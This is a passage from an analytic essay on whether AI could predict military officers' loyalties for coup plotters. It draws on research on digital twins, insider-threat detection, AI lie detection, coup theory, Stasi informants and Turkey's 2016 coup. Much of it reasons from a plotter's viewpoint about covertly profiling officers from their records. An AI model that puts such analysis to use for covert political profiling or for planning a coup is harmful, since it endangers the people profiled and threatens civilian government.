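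Park and colleagues got a better result on that last point. Their fullest simulations agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. They predicted answers to an established survey, partly from answers to other questions in the same survey, while Peng and colleagues often used new tasks. The newer model may also have helped, but Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a benchmark on which giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals.

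The people in these studies volunteered to describe themselves and risked little by being honest. A plotter would have to simulate officers who had never agreed to an interview, using messages and records those officers had produced for other purposes.

### Predictions from army records

The US Army has applied machine learning to its own records to identify soldiers at risk of suicide. Suicide is a very different problem from disloyalty, but this is a rare case in which researchers could compare predictions about soldiers with what later happened.

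*The Army Study to Assess Risk and Resilience in Servicemembers (Army STARRS)* describes a model that predicts suicide in the year after a soldier leaves a psychiatric hospital. The model ranked the risks well, since the 5% of hospital stays it rated riskiest preceded 52.9% of the suicides. But its precision was low, because even that group had only about 4 suicides for every 100 soldiers followed for a year.

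Such a ranking is useful to doctors because they can offer extra care to everyone in the group, and a false alarm usually does little harm. A plotter who approached the wrong officer because of a false alarm could be killed.

The same research shows how much people hide when they fear for their careers. *SAFEGUARD* (Nassif, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 95% of soldiers' suicide attempts were by people who had not reported suicidal thoughts at their compulsory health assessment in the previous six months. Adding administrative records to the assessment improved the predictions significantly, so records can partly make up for concealment. But the army could learn what to look for from years of known cases in its own ranks.

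### Insider-threat detection

Companies and governments also monitor staff computers for insider threats, meaning employees who steal data, commit sabotage or carelessly expose secrets. Real records are hard to obtain, so much of the research uses invented ones.

Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, gave two language models 385 artificial log entries, four of which were threats. Each model went through the entries three times and caught all four threats every time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also raised 35 to 42 false alarms per run, so it classified about 90% of the entries correctly, but only about 9% of its alarms were correct. GPT-4o raised at least 165 false alarms per run, and about 2% of its alarms were correct. A program that never raised an alarm would have classified 99% of the entries correctly. Both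 models are now old and four threats is a tiny sample, but the false alarms follow the same arithmetic as the example of the 1,000 officers.

Better systems raise fewer false alarms. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports a detector that found 81% of the insiders in CERT, a standard dataset, with a precision of 58%. The detector cut false alarms from about 80 a day to about six. The CERT records are synthetic, although the paper treats them as those of a real company, so these results may not carry over to a real workplace.

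*Chimera* (2025) tested for that problem. Five security experts gave the CERT records an average of 1.78 out of 5 for realism. Four detectors trained on CERT had a precision of 88% to 96% on other CERT records. Their precision fell to between 30% and 35% on simulated companies with more realistic records, where three of them flagged everything. But one detector trained on a simulated technology company performed almost as well on a simulated bank or hospital.

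The choice of language model also matters, and a single score can hide the differences. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) had ten models pick out suspicious employees in a simulated company and then give a verdict on them. Models with equally accurate verdicts had first-stage false alarm rates that differed about a hundredfold. Some weaker models detected a telephone fraud attack but blamed the employee whose account the attacker had used.

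All these systems look for traces of what an employee has already done, such as copying files at night. An officer who has joined a plot may leave traces too, but one who would join only if someone asked him next month has done nothing yet, so his records may show nothing.

### AI lie detection

Someone who can question officers could ask about their loyalty and use AI to judge whether they are lying. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 3,653 models that classified written or transcribed statements as truthful or deceptive. Average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies. It was 83.6% when 90% of the statements were of one type, but giving every statement the more common label would have been 90% accurate.

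A lie detector that caught 74.4% of liars and cleared 74.4% of honest people would flag about 280 of the 1,000 officers, assuming that the 50 joiners lied about their loyalty and the rest told the truth. Only 37 of those flagged would be joiners, a precision of 13%. Accuracy would probably be lower than 74.4% in an army. It fell by up to 4.7 percentage points when researchers used different data for testing and training, and it can drop to chance when the type of lie changes. This can happen when a model trained on lies about opinions has to recognise lies about intentions, which an officer hiding his willingness to join would tell.

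General-purpose language models have mostly been worse at detecting deception than models trained to do it. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) collected 39,200 judgements from four language models on 700 statements. The models were right about 54.5% of the time, roughly as often as people usually are. Giving them material from seven theories of deception did not change their accuracy, but it did change how often they judged statements to be true, which was 32% of the time with one theory and 88% with another.

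An overly suspicious model can look impressive if nobody checks how often it wrongly accuses honest people. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies of an older Google model. Its best accuracy was 57.7%, and it fell to 15.9% in one test with a realistic mix of liars and honest people. The university's account, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), reports that in one study the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. With those error rates, it would flag about 808 of the 1,000 officers, and 5% of those flagged would be joiners, almost the same share as in the whole army.

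### The Pentagon's polygraph project

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for access to secrets, has been trying to modernise the polygraph. Defense News obtained slides from 2021 to 2025 that describe research on AI to analyse text, voices and faces. One undated slide sets a goal of interpreting an interviewee's feelings with 75% accuracy. But a correct reading of fear would not show whether an officer was lying or only afraid of losing his career. Defense News summarises the research on detecting lies through AI analysis of speech, voices and faces as giving odds of about 50:50. That is too pessimistic for the best specialised systems. *DeceptionX* (2026), for instance, reports about 70% accuracy on one set of recordings.

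In October 2026, after Defense News asked about criticism of the slides, DCSA said that active research for its "Modernizing Polygraph" effort did not include generative AI, large language models, voice analysis, facial expression coding or the analysis of micro-expressions (very brief facial movements). The agency said it would keep monitoring new techniques. It did not address other AI models in the slides that scan speech and writing for signs of deception, and it declined to explain the project's scope.

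The statement doesn't rule out AI altogether. Digital Trends' *The Pentagon wants an AI lie detector* describes a budget request of $6.42 million for fiscal 2027, and about $30.3 million through 2031, for a programme called Polygraph Next. The programme would use contactless sensors, and machine learning to help score the results. Its stated purposes include vetting personnel and detecting insider threats.

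Better scoring can't fix the polygraph's lack of ground truth. A 2003 review by the US National Academies found the evidence for polygraph screening limited and weak. In Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l’IA*, the legal scholar Kyri Kotsoglou objects that AI may find new patterns in people's physical responses, but nothing shows that these patterns indicate lies, because nobody knows who was lying in past tests. A related DCSA project tried to detect lies from eye movements. According to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*, trials on defence intelligence personnel gave mixed results, and the agency then commissioned a national laboratory to write a new algorithm.

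An inaccurate test may still be useful to a government. Marion Oswald, another legal scholar, told reporters that polygraph tests serve to pressure people to confess. An officer who believes the machine works may admit to something it could not have detected. A plotter working in secret cannot use a test this way, because the officer would have to know about it.

### Why a coup is harder to predict

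Prediction systems learn from examples, and coups provide few of them. A single failed attempt may involve thousands of soldiers, but they all face the same leaders and hear much the same news, so an analyst learns less from them than from thousands of independent decisions. Most armies have no recent record of which serving officers joined, resisted or waited. Turkey has one from the 2016 attempt, but its purge targeted officers for suspected membership of the Gülen movement as well as for their conduct.

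Examples from other armies may mislead. The insider-threat detectors that flagged everything had been trained on one set of simulated office workers and applied to another. An analyst who used the Spanish officers of 1936 to predict the conduct of another country's officers today would be comparing groups that differ much more.

Circumstances can also change after the analyst makes a prediction. A commander who would not support a coup today might support one a month later, after the president has cancelled an election. Even the commander may not know what he would do. The people in Park and colleagues' study changed their answers to about one survey question in five after only two weeks, though nothing had forced them to reconsider.

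Preference falsification, in which people hide their real views, makes prediction even harder. Flynt built a form of it into the simulated company. The disgruntled employee's messages became passive-aggressive, but the malicious employee's were deliberately neutral. Screening the messages for resentment would have flagged the disgruntled employee but not the malicious one, who was more dangerous.

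### How predictions could improve

Many of these results come from outdated models, and better ones may extract more from the same records. Progress in lie detection gives only modest support for this hope. Loconte and colleagues found that accuracy had barely improved over 25 years of increasingly advanced methods, although most of the language models in their data were prompted but not trained for the task. Even a stronger model could not predict officers' conduct well from messages that contain little information about it.

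Richer data might make predictions more accurate. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews and surveys predicted attitudes about 12 percentage points more accurately than demographic facts did. Removing 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A security service with years of an officer's messages would have far more text than that, including things he would never tell an interviewer. Academic researchers have no comparable data, so they may be underestimating what a government could do.

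A plotter's task may also be easier than searching a whole army. Suppose a plotter is considering 40 commanders, half of whom would join. The test that had a precision of 30% among 1,000 officers would flag 18 of the 40, and 16 of those 18 would be joiners. The plotter might need only three or four of them and could start with those ranked most likely to join. Peng and colleagues found that detailed information improved their digital twins' ability to tell people apart more than their ability to predict exact answers. On one question about feeling a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 while accuracy barely changed.

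This is a serious objection to relying on the 30% figure. It applies best in an army where discontent is already widespread. Where the government has filled the key posts with people it trusts, perhaps only two of the 40 commanders would join. The same test would then flag about five officers, fewer than two of whom would join. The plotter would also need to know which situation he was in, and his estimate of the base rate could be badly wrong.

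An AI system may not have to be very accurate to improve on a plotter's own judgement, since people are poor at recognising lies. But without a record of how often plotters have judged their colleagues correctly, nobody can say how accurate it would have to be.

### A test that would not profile officers

Researchers could test the claim on volunteers outside the armed forces. Groups of ten colleagues would agree to share their work records and messages, and later play a game for money. Each player would privately choose whether to back a challenger to the group's leader, defend the leader or wait. The rules would reward players who hid their intentions. The researchers would seal their predictions of these choices before the game.

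Loconte and colleagues recommend "freezing" a trained model before testing it on newly collected data, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the answers. Here, the new data should come from an organisation absent from the training data. The researchers should compare the model's predictions with two simple alternatives, always predicting the most common choice and asking the players' own colleagues to guess. They could publish the error rates without releasing the model or the signs it relied on.

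With 100 groups, the test could also show whether the errors were correlated. If the predictions were 90% accurate and their errors independent, all ten predictions in a group would be right in about 35 groups. If all ten were right in many more groups than that, and four or more were wrong in several others, that would suggest the errors were correlated.

Historical data would allow a more limited test. Researchers could fit a statistical model to most of the Spanish officers of 1936, all long dead, using only what was known before July, and see how well it predicted the rest. A language model would be unsuitable because its training data may include what happened. Peng and colleagues saw signs of this problem when their twins reproduced a well-known psychological effect in its classic form but not in a new version.

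If the AI could not predict what volunteers did in the game, that would be strong evidence against the idea, because the volunteers would have handed over their data and had little to fear. A correct prediction would be harder to interpret, because the volunteers would not be risking prison or execution, as officers in a real coup would.

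## Why predictions about individuals do not add up to a forecast of the coup

A model that predicted volunteers' choices well might still fail to predict the outcome of a coup, because officers in a coup watch one another, and what each of them does depends partly on what he thinks the rest will do. A plotter could know every officer's opinions and still not know who would win. How much this matters depends on what decides coups, and political scientists disagree about that.

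### Three models of a coup

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh compares three explanations of why some coups succeed. One treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger and better organised side wins. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) links this view to the strategist Edward Luttwak, who stressed secrecy, speed and tactical skill. Another treats a coup as a violent election, in which officers back the side they agree with.

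Singh prefers to treat a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted by Good Authority. Officers back the side they expect most of their colleagues to back, even if they dislike it. Unpopular plotters can then win by making their success look certain, which would explain why plotters so often seize the radio station.

| If a coup resembles | The winner is the side that | What a perfect map of loyalties would give a plotter |
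|---|---|---|
| A battle | Has the stronger and faster forces | The units on each side, but not how well they would fight |
| An election | More officers prefer | Nearly the whole answer |
| A coordination game | Officers expect to win | What officers want, but not what they expect of one another |

Singh's most direct evidence comes from interviews about seven coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. According to Orbach, most of the officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little effect on which side they took. They said they chose the likely winner out of self-interest and because they felt responsible for their soldiers. Protecting one's men is a flattering explanation for having changed sides, so some caution is warranted. But these accounts fit the fact that most coups kill few people. Both sides belong to the same army and hope to govern the country afterwards, and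 the losers usually surrender or flee.

### Success rates by rank

Singh also counted coup attempts worldwide. His definition, quoted in Anderson (2016), *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, is close to Powell and Thyne's and also excludes mere conspiracies. But it requires that some part of the military, police or security forces be involved, and that a successful attempt bring in a substantively different government.

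Singh found 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which (238) succeeded. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports that 197 of the 471 came from the middle and lower ranks and the other 274 from the top. Coups were more likely to succeed when their leaders held higher ranks. Singh considers this evidence against the battle model, because majors and colonels command the fighting units while generals mostly command other officers. He thinks generals do better because they have the connections and authority to persuade everyone that the coup has already succeeded.

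In their own data on 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017, Albrecht and colleagues found that officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, and other officers in 29%. They classified coup leaders by political position, not strictly by rank. Colonel Nasser of Egypt, for example, counts as an outsider for his 1952 coup but as a member of the elite for his 1954 coup, because by then he sat in the ruling junta.

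The gap does not prove Singh right, because a higher rank may also bring more hard power, so the battle model could explain the same figures, as Sutton (2016) points out in *Seizing Power*, a review of the book. Sutton also notes that Singh's statistical case depends on only two correlates of success, the plotters' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups.

Data on how many people took part are no more decisive. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) examines 839 country-years with at least one coup attempt. The attempt succeeded in 71 of the 82 cases where it had broad support, in none of the 198 where it was a narrow conspiracy, and in 55% of the remaining 559. The complete absence of successful narrow conspiracies is suspicious, and coders may be more inclined to call a coup a narrow conspiracy if it failed. Broad support could also mean more guns, more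 approval or a stronger expectation of victory, so all three models would predict that it helps.

### How one officer can go either way

Suppose that an officer gains 1 by joining a coup that succeeds, loses 3 by joining one that fails, and gets 0 by staying out. If he thinks the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, the expected value of joining is:

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3

Suppose an officer would gain 1 by joining a coup that succeeds and lose 3 by joining one that fails. Joining has a positive expected value only if he thinks the probability of success, *p*, is above 75%. At 70%, joining is worth −0.2 and he stays in barracks. At 80%, it is worth +0.2 and he joins, although his sympathies are the same. Baker and colleagues' model has the same structure. In it, a person who would gain *b* from success or lose *k* from failure joins if they think the probability of success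 is above *k* ÷ (*b* + *k*).

Sympathies still matter in this formula, because an officer who hates the government gains more from its fall. In the next table, the loss from a failed coup stays at 3 and the gain varies.

| Officer | Gain if the coup succeeds | Joins if success seems likelier than | At 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 3 | 50% | Joins | Joins | Joins |
| Mildly favourable | 1 | 75% | Stays out | Joins | Joins |
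| Almost indifferent | ⅓ | 90% | Stays out | Stays out | Joins |

With a perfect map of loyalties, a plotter could rank three officers by how likely they were to join the coup, but still could not predict how many would join. A single convincing rumour could raise the officers' estimates of the coup's chance of success from 60% to 95% within an hour.

The winners of a coup may also punish officers who stayed out. If each of those officers faces a penalty of 1, the mildly favourable officer will join once he thinks the chance of success is above 60%, instead of 75%. So his disposition depends partly on how vindictive he thinks the plotters are. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) builds a model in which fear of punishment pushes undecided officers to choose a side early. Vindictiveness helps the plotters only up to a point, because few officers want to join a junta that might later purge them.

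Capozza similarly argues that if plotters move as soon as their chances justify the risk, the success rate of coups measures the odds that plotters demand rather than the strength of the governments they attack. Generals might then succeed more often because they have more to lose and wait for a better moment. Taken literally, elite officers' 76% success rate would mean that they had about three times as much to lose as to gain. The other officers' 29% would mean that they stood to gain more than twice what they could lose, which is hard to believe of men risking execution unless they valued power enormously. They may instead have overestimated their chances.

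### One wrong entry in a nearly perfect map

An officer's estimate of whether a coup will succeed depends largely on how many others have already acted. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used the example of a riot to study this kind of decision. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before he does.

Granovetter imagines a square with 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. The riot grows until all 100 have joined.

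If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act, so the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would probably call the first crowd a mob of radicals and the second a group of solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

If each of 100 officers will join a coup once a certain number of others have joined, an analyst might list their thresholds as 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, and forecast that all 100 will join. But if the officer listed at 1 really had a threshold of 2, only one officer would join, even though the other 99 entries were right and this one was off by only one. Errors of the same size elsewhere in the list could do less damage. If the officer listed at 60 really had a threshold of 61, the coup would stop at 60 officers. If the officer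 listed at 2 really had a threshold of 1, all 100 would still join. The share of correct entries is therefore a poor guide to how good the forecast will be.

An army can also support a coup almost unanimously and still not attempt one. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a group in which everybody has a threshold of 1, meaning that each member would act as soon as one other person did, but nobody goes first. An accurate map of loyalties in such an army would show overwhelming support for a coup, even though the coup would never start.

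Macy and Evtushenko also found that Granovetter's example exaggerates how fragile large groups are, because it assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their simulations, people occasionally acted too early or held back, with an average error rate of about 3%. In one set of groups of 100, about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone under exact thresholds, and the rest failed. With the errors added, every group eventually reached full participation, because someone always acted early where the cascade would otherwise have stopped.

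This is less reassuring for a plotter than it sounds, because groups of ten remained very hard to predict, and ten is closer to the number of commanders whose units might decide a coup. After 100 rounds, the standard deviation of participation across these groups was still about 21 percentage points, compared with 27 under exact thresholds. Officers also have far fewer than 100 chances to see what others are doing and reconsider during a coup that lasts one night.

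### What officers know about one another

*Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) offers a formal model of where officers' expectations come from. In the model, officers want to join a coup only if others join too. Once a government has survived an attempt, they all know that it is fairly strong, and they all know that the others know. Each may then hold back, however unhappy he becomes, because he expects the others to do so. But the model also allows outcomes in which officers attempt another coup, so the same discontent can lead to a coup or to years of quiet, depending on which the officers have come to expect.

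Protests can change these expectations. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, argue that members of the elite learn about the government from a protest and, because it is public, also learn what their colleagues have seen, which leads them to "overreact" to it. An officer who privately learned the same facts about the government's unpopularity would have less reason to act. Casper and Tyson found that protests were more strongly linked to coups in countries with free media.

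If a plotter keeps an AI analysis of officers' loyalties secret, the officers do not learn from it what their colleagues think. The analysis might show him that 80 of the army's 100 officers want the president gone, but each of the 80 could still believe that he is almost alone in wanting this.

Baker and colleagues' model gives a more exact measure of how much this uncertainty can protect a government. Suppose a coup succeeds if a certain share of the officers joins, and each officer has very good but slightly different information about that share. An officer on the borderline between joining and staying out can't tell whether his colleagues are more or less optimistic than he is, so any turnout seems to him as likely as any other. If the coup needs 40% of the officers, he puts its chance of success at 60%. If he gains 1 from joining a coup that succeeds and loses 3 from joining one that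 fails, he needs a 75% chance of success, so he joins only if the coup needs no more than a quarter of the officers. A government that 30% of the officers could overthrow would therefore survive, even if all of them would gain from its fall.

Real officers may not reason this way. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments have given models of this type only limited support, and that people often seem to think just a few steps ahead about what others will do. When they fitted their basic model to real coups, they estimated that participants misjudged a government's strength by about as much as governments differ in strength. That estimate is very rough because it depends on treating coups labelled "popular" as having over 90% participation and "conspiratorial" ones as having under 10%.

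### Moscow, August 1991

Singh applied the coordination model to the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, in August 1991. Beth Rabinowitz, a political scientist, writes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that all the high-level officers supported the coup. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, led the opposition from the Russian parliament building with much weaker forces. A forecast based on the generals' loyalties would have predicted an easy victory for the plotters.

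According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, Yeltsin's side won by changing what people expected. It portrayed the plotters as decrepit old generals whom officers and soldiers were deserting in large numbers. Much of this was misinformation, but it made the plotters almost certain that their troops would disobey an order to attack the parliament, and they called off the assault at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

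Members of Alpha, a KGB special forces unit assigned to the assault, later said that they had refused to storm the building. If so, the plotters' fear was at least partly justified. The men may have been unwilling to kill civilians under any circumstances, or they may have thought that the coup was failing and that they would take the blame for a massacre. A good enough map of loyalties could have revealed in advance an absolute objection to killing civilians, but not a judgement that the men formed only after the coup began. They also described their refusal after Yeltsin had won, when it reflected well on them. Since the attack never took place, nobody knows how many of the other troops would have obeyed.

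### Cases where loyalty mattered more

Singh's critics agree that officers watch one another, but some think he gives too little weight to conviction. Their best example is one Singh studied himself, the 1967 attempt to overthrow Ghana's military government, the National Liberation Council. The conspirators gained control of the messaging and created what Singh calls a "fog of coup", which discouraged high-level officers from opposing them. Then mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters.

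Singh treats the attempt as a near success that supports his coordination model, while Rabinowitz thinks it shows that military loyalty mattered more than coordination and messaging. Each is right about some of the officers. The senior ones hesitated, as Singh's model predicts, so a list of their political preferences would have been a poor guide to their actions. But the officers who made the arrests acted while the plotters still appeared to be winning. An analyst who had identified those few men, and known they would be in a position to act, could have forecast the failure.

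Orbach's main examples come from before 1950, when Singh's data begin. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied large parts of central Tokyo. The army's leaders were divided on the first day, and some undecided officers considered joining. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rising down, and nobody with influence could support it any longer. Even the rebels regarded his authority as divine and claimed only to be removing his bad advisers. A map of loyalties would have correctly shown that officers on both sides were loyal to the emperor, but an analyst could have used it to predict the outcome only if they also knew what the emperor would say.

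Loyalty can also limit what officers are willing to believe. In Germany in July 1944, both the conspirators and their enemies assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive. After news spread that he had survived, the conspirators kept telling colleagues that the whole army was with them, but Orbach argues that this no longer sounded credible. Signals mattered, but the army's attachment to Hitler determined which ones could work.

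The failed coup in Turkey in 2016 is a weaker objection to the coordination model. The plotters seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation, which is roughly what plotters should do under Singh's theory, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that one broadcast can no longer settle what a whole country believes. The case counts against Singh's emphasis on broadcasting and his view that street protests rarely stop coups. But officers who saw that Erdoğan was free and the streets were full also had new reason to expect the coup to fail, and the coordination model predicts that they would then avoid joining it.

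Critics also question how far the theory extends. Orbach suspects that some of Singh's conclusions reflect African conditions, because seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Sutton notes that the theory requires both sides to care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own beliefs. Anderson doubts that one abstract model can cover both countries where bloodless coups are routine and countries like Chile, where the coup against President Allende broke with an established political order.

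Rabinowitz raises the possibility that plotters can get their message across only when the army or the public already considers the government illegitimate. If so, officers' opinions would help determine what they could be persuaded to expect, and a map of those opinions would be of some use in predicting the outcome, even in a coordination game.

### When a map would help

A map is most useful for finding commanders whose choice does not depend on anyone else's. In Granovetter's terms, these are the people with a threshold of 0, who will act alone, and those who will never join. If a loyalist of the second kind commands the guard force in the capital, the plotters will have to fight him whatever they broadcast. If other officers know that he will resist, they will think the coup less likely to succeed, and some who would otherwise have joined will stay out.

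Luttwak, whom Anderson quotes, complained that coups are unpredictable because they depend on the ambitions of "a few strategically well placed individuals". That is a reason to study those individuals closely, but firmly loyal and cautiously loyal officers look much alike in peacetime. Both obey orders and praise the government, and preference falsification makes their words even less informative. The difference becomes visible when the government seems to be losing, a situation most officers never face.

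A moderately accurate map can also produce the right forecast when opinion is lopsided. Suppose that 40 of an army's 100 officers would act without waiting for anyone, and that the other 60 have thresholds of 1 to 60, one officer at each. The first 40 would bring in another 40, and those 80 would bring in the rest. No single mistake in the map would change the forecast that all 100 join. A moderately accurate map would also be enough for an army where hardly anyone would join even a coup that was going well.

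Predicting individual officers' loyalties helps least when most officers are waiting to see what happens, as the neutral troops around Saigon may have been in 1963. Better files on individual officers would not have shown which side those troops would eventually expect to win.

An AI system could try to overcome this by revising its predictions as events unfolded. But during the coup it would rely on many of the same broadcasts, rumours and claims of support as the officers, and both sides in the coup would have strong reasons to falsify them.

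## Whether data analysis could replace informants inside the forces

Even if an AI system cannot forecast who will win a coup, it might spare a plotter the danger of sounding out officers beforehand. Plotters and governments have both relied on informants, who secretly report on their colleagues in the forces. But informants supply more than facts about other officers.

### What informants supply, and what they cost

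Informants hear private talk that never reaches a file, such as the news in 1936 that General Cabanellas had joined the Spanish conspiracy. They also report sudden changes. The Middle East Institute's *Unpacking Turkey's Failed Coup* mentions a theory that officers from the Gülen movement brought the 2016 attempt forward to July after hearing rumours of a purge planned for a meeting on 1 August. An analyst working from the previous year's messages would not have known about this change of plan.

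Someone who has served beside an officer can judge whether he keeps his nerve, and can vouch for him. Before Joseph Goebbels sent for Major Remer in July 1944, Lieutenant Hagen staked his own life on Remer's reliability, so Goebbels had the opinion of someone who would suffer if it was wrong. A contact can also test an officer's commitment by asking him to take a small risk for the plot. If the officer does it, he has shown that he is willing to act, and he now has something to hide.

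Informants may also betray the people they report to, or work for both sides. Some exaggerate, like the Brazilian policeman who said that "100%" of the troops had wanted to act. Others tell the listener what he hopes to hear, and he often has no second source to check it against.

### The Stasi's informants in the East German army

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, built one of the densest known networks of informants in an army. In 1954 its minister said he wanted enough good informants to "hear the grass grow", according to Chronik der Wende's *Inoffizieller Mitarbeiter*. The Stasi's *Richtlinie 1/58* (1958), a directive on working with informants, ranked them as the ministry's most important tool and valued them for being adaptable and mobile.

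According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's records, Main Department I, which watched the army and the border troops, ran 22,585 informants in 1987. In 1986 it was responsible for just under 300,000 soldiers and civilian staff, so it had about one informant for every 13 people, compared with one for every 89 citizens in East Germany as a whole. The ratio within the forces was somewhat lower, because some informants neither served in the forces nor worked for them. About half of the department's 2,223 posts were for staff who handled informants, who had roughly 20 each.

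Despite this effort, the department was pursuing only 59 full secret investigations and 312 checks on individuals in 1988. The army may have been loyal, soldiers who suspected a roommate of reporting on them may have kept quiet, or the informants may have missed what mattered. No part of the East German army attempted a coup, so the figures fit all three explanations.

The Stasi did not fully trust its informants. Its internal dictionary, the *Wörterbuch der politisch-operativen Arbeit* (1985), called for constant checks on the honesty of informants who worked behind a cover job. According to *The Stasi Files Unveiled*, officers became uneasy when an informant's friendship with the person under observation seemed genuine, although the friendship was what made him useful. The reports were also slanted. Heidemeyer notes in *Akten-Einsichten* that the files concentrate on things going wrong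 because the Stasi's task was to find them.

After former officers of Hungary's pre-communist army joined the 1956 uprising, the East German leadership worried about its own veterans of Hitler's Wehrmacht, who numbered about 500 in an officer corps of 17,600 (Wenzke 1999). The Stasi checked every one of them who held a leading post at division level or above. It rated most of those in the army's leadership as politically unreliable and noted their Western connections. But about half of all East German officers had relatives in the West, so a Western connection was weak evidence about any one officer. Some of the Wehrmacht veterans in responsible positions were themselves informing on their comrades. The party decided in February 1957 to remove most of the veterans, and only 67 were still serving by March 1964, so nobody learned how the dismissed men would have acted in a crisis.

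Main Department I, which also spied on West German forces near the border, did much worse abroad. Wenzel's *Die Grenztruppen der DDR und die Schleusungen des MfS* quotes the deputy minister responsible for the department. He told a meeting in November 1988 that in recent years it had managed to place a source only in the West Berlin police, and not in the West German army, the federal border guard or the Bavarian border police. A foreign government that backs a coup has the same difficulty placing sources, so it would gain more from analysis at a distance than would plotters who already have friends in the army.

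### The major who reported the 2016 plot in Turkey

On 13 July 2016 a Turkish army pilot, publicly known only as Major O.K., was on holiday with his family when Major Deniz Aldemir called him back to duty. Two days later they talked in Aldemir's car. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish major says he notified intelligence agency of possible coup attempt* reports O.K.'s testimony that Aldemir told him to switch off his phone, turned up the radio, and said he knew O.K. was "from the movement". Aldemir told him that he would seize Hakan Fidan, the head of the intelligence agency MİT, by helicopter that night, that O.K. would fly too, and that a lot of blood would be shed. O.K. left the barracks at about 13:55, texted Aldemir that he could not fly, and took a taxi to MİT.

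Aldemir had wrongly predicted O.K.'s behavior from his affiliation. O.K. admitted that he had known the movement since his schooldays but said he had stopped attending its meetings after 2014. Daily Sabah's *No charges for officer who said coup is coming* (2018) reports that prosecutors investigated him for two years before dropping the case, so he had good reason to date the break early. Whenever he left, years of membership had not made him willing to join a coup.

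MİT was slow to recognize the significance of O.K.'s report. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *New details on tipoff to MİT on July 15*, about an hour and a half passed between the start of his interview and the call to the general staff. He testified that he had warned of a possible coup, but earlier news reports said he had mentioned only a kidnapping. DW's *Questions abound, one year after Turkey's coup that wasn't* describes his report as a warning that plotters would seize Fidan at 03:00. Al-Monitor (2016) reports that MİT had received similar raw reports before, so its officers had reason to wonder whether this was another false alarm. Officials were still trying to confirm the first report five hours after it came in, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Intelligence failure in the coup attempt?*.

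MİT could at least ask O.K. to find out more. Its officers had him phone Aldemir, then proposed wiring him and sending him back to the army aviation school. He went, and found no night flights on the schedule. Soon afterwards Aldemir told him they had a flight "right now", and O.K. saw men gathering around a table of weapons and night-vision equipment. An analyst reading the schedule would have concluded that nothing was happening. But the newspaper's timeline suggests that O.K. saw these preparations no earlier than 21:36, when the plotters had already seized Hulusi Akar, the chief of the general staff.

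His first report had more effect. At 18:30 Akar ordered units across the country to halt all aircraft and armoured vehicles. The plotters realised they might soon be arrested and brought the start forward from 03:00 to about 21:00. The indictment described in Benli's *Coup soldier ordered earlier mobilization after intel chief meeting* alleges that Lieutenant General İlhan Talu ordered the early start after seeing Fidan in a meeting with Akar. Both accounts may be true.

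Al-Monitor says the early start prevented the plotters from establishing proper command and control. The experts cited by Daily Sabah count the early start among the main reasons the coup failed, because people were still awake and could fill the streets. Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey*, give more weight to the crowds, the media and the opposition parties, which made it harder for the plotters to win over officers who were waiting to see what happened. The top commanders had also refused to support the coup. The coup might well have failed even if it had started at 03:00, but far fewer people would have been awake to answer the president's call.

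Analysing data without contacting officers would have avoided part of this danger. If the plotters had known that O.K. had drifted away from the movement, they could have left him on holiday. But Aldemir was giving him a mission, not sounding him out, and somebody would have had to tell any other pilot the same thing.

### The argument for replacement

The case for doing without informants rests on five premises.

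1. Officers' dispositions leave traces in records and messages.
2. Plotters can obtain the traces without anyone noticing.
3. An AI model can read the traces well enough.
4. Reading them is safer than asking the officers.
5. Plotters who know what an officer would do don't need his promise.

If all five are true, a plotter needs no informants. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time. A plotter who just wants to use fewer informants does not need all five to be true.

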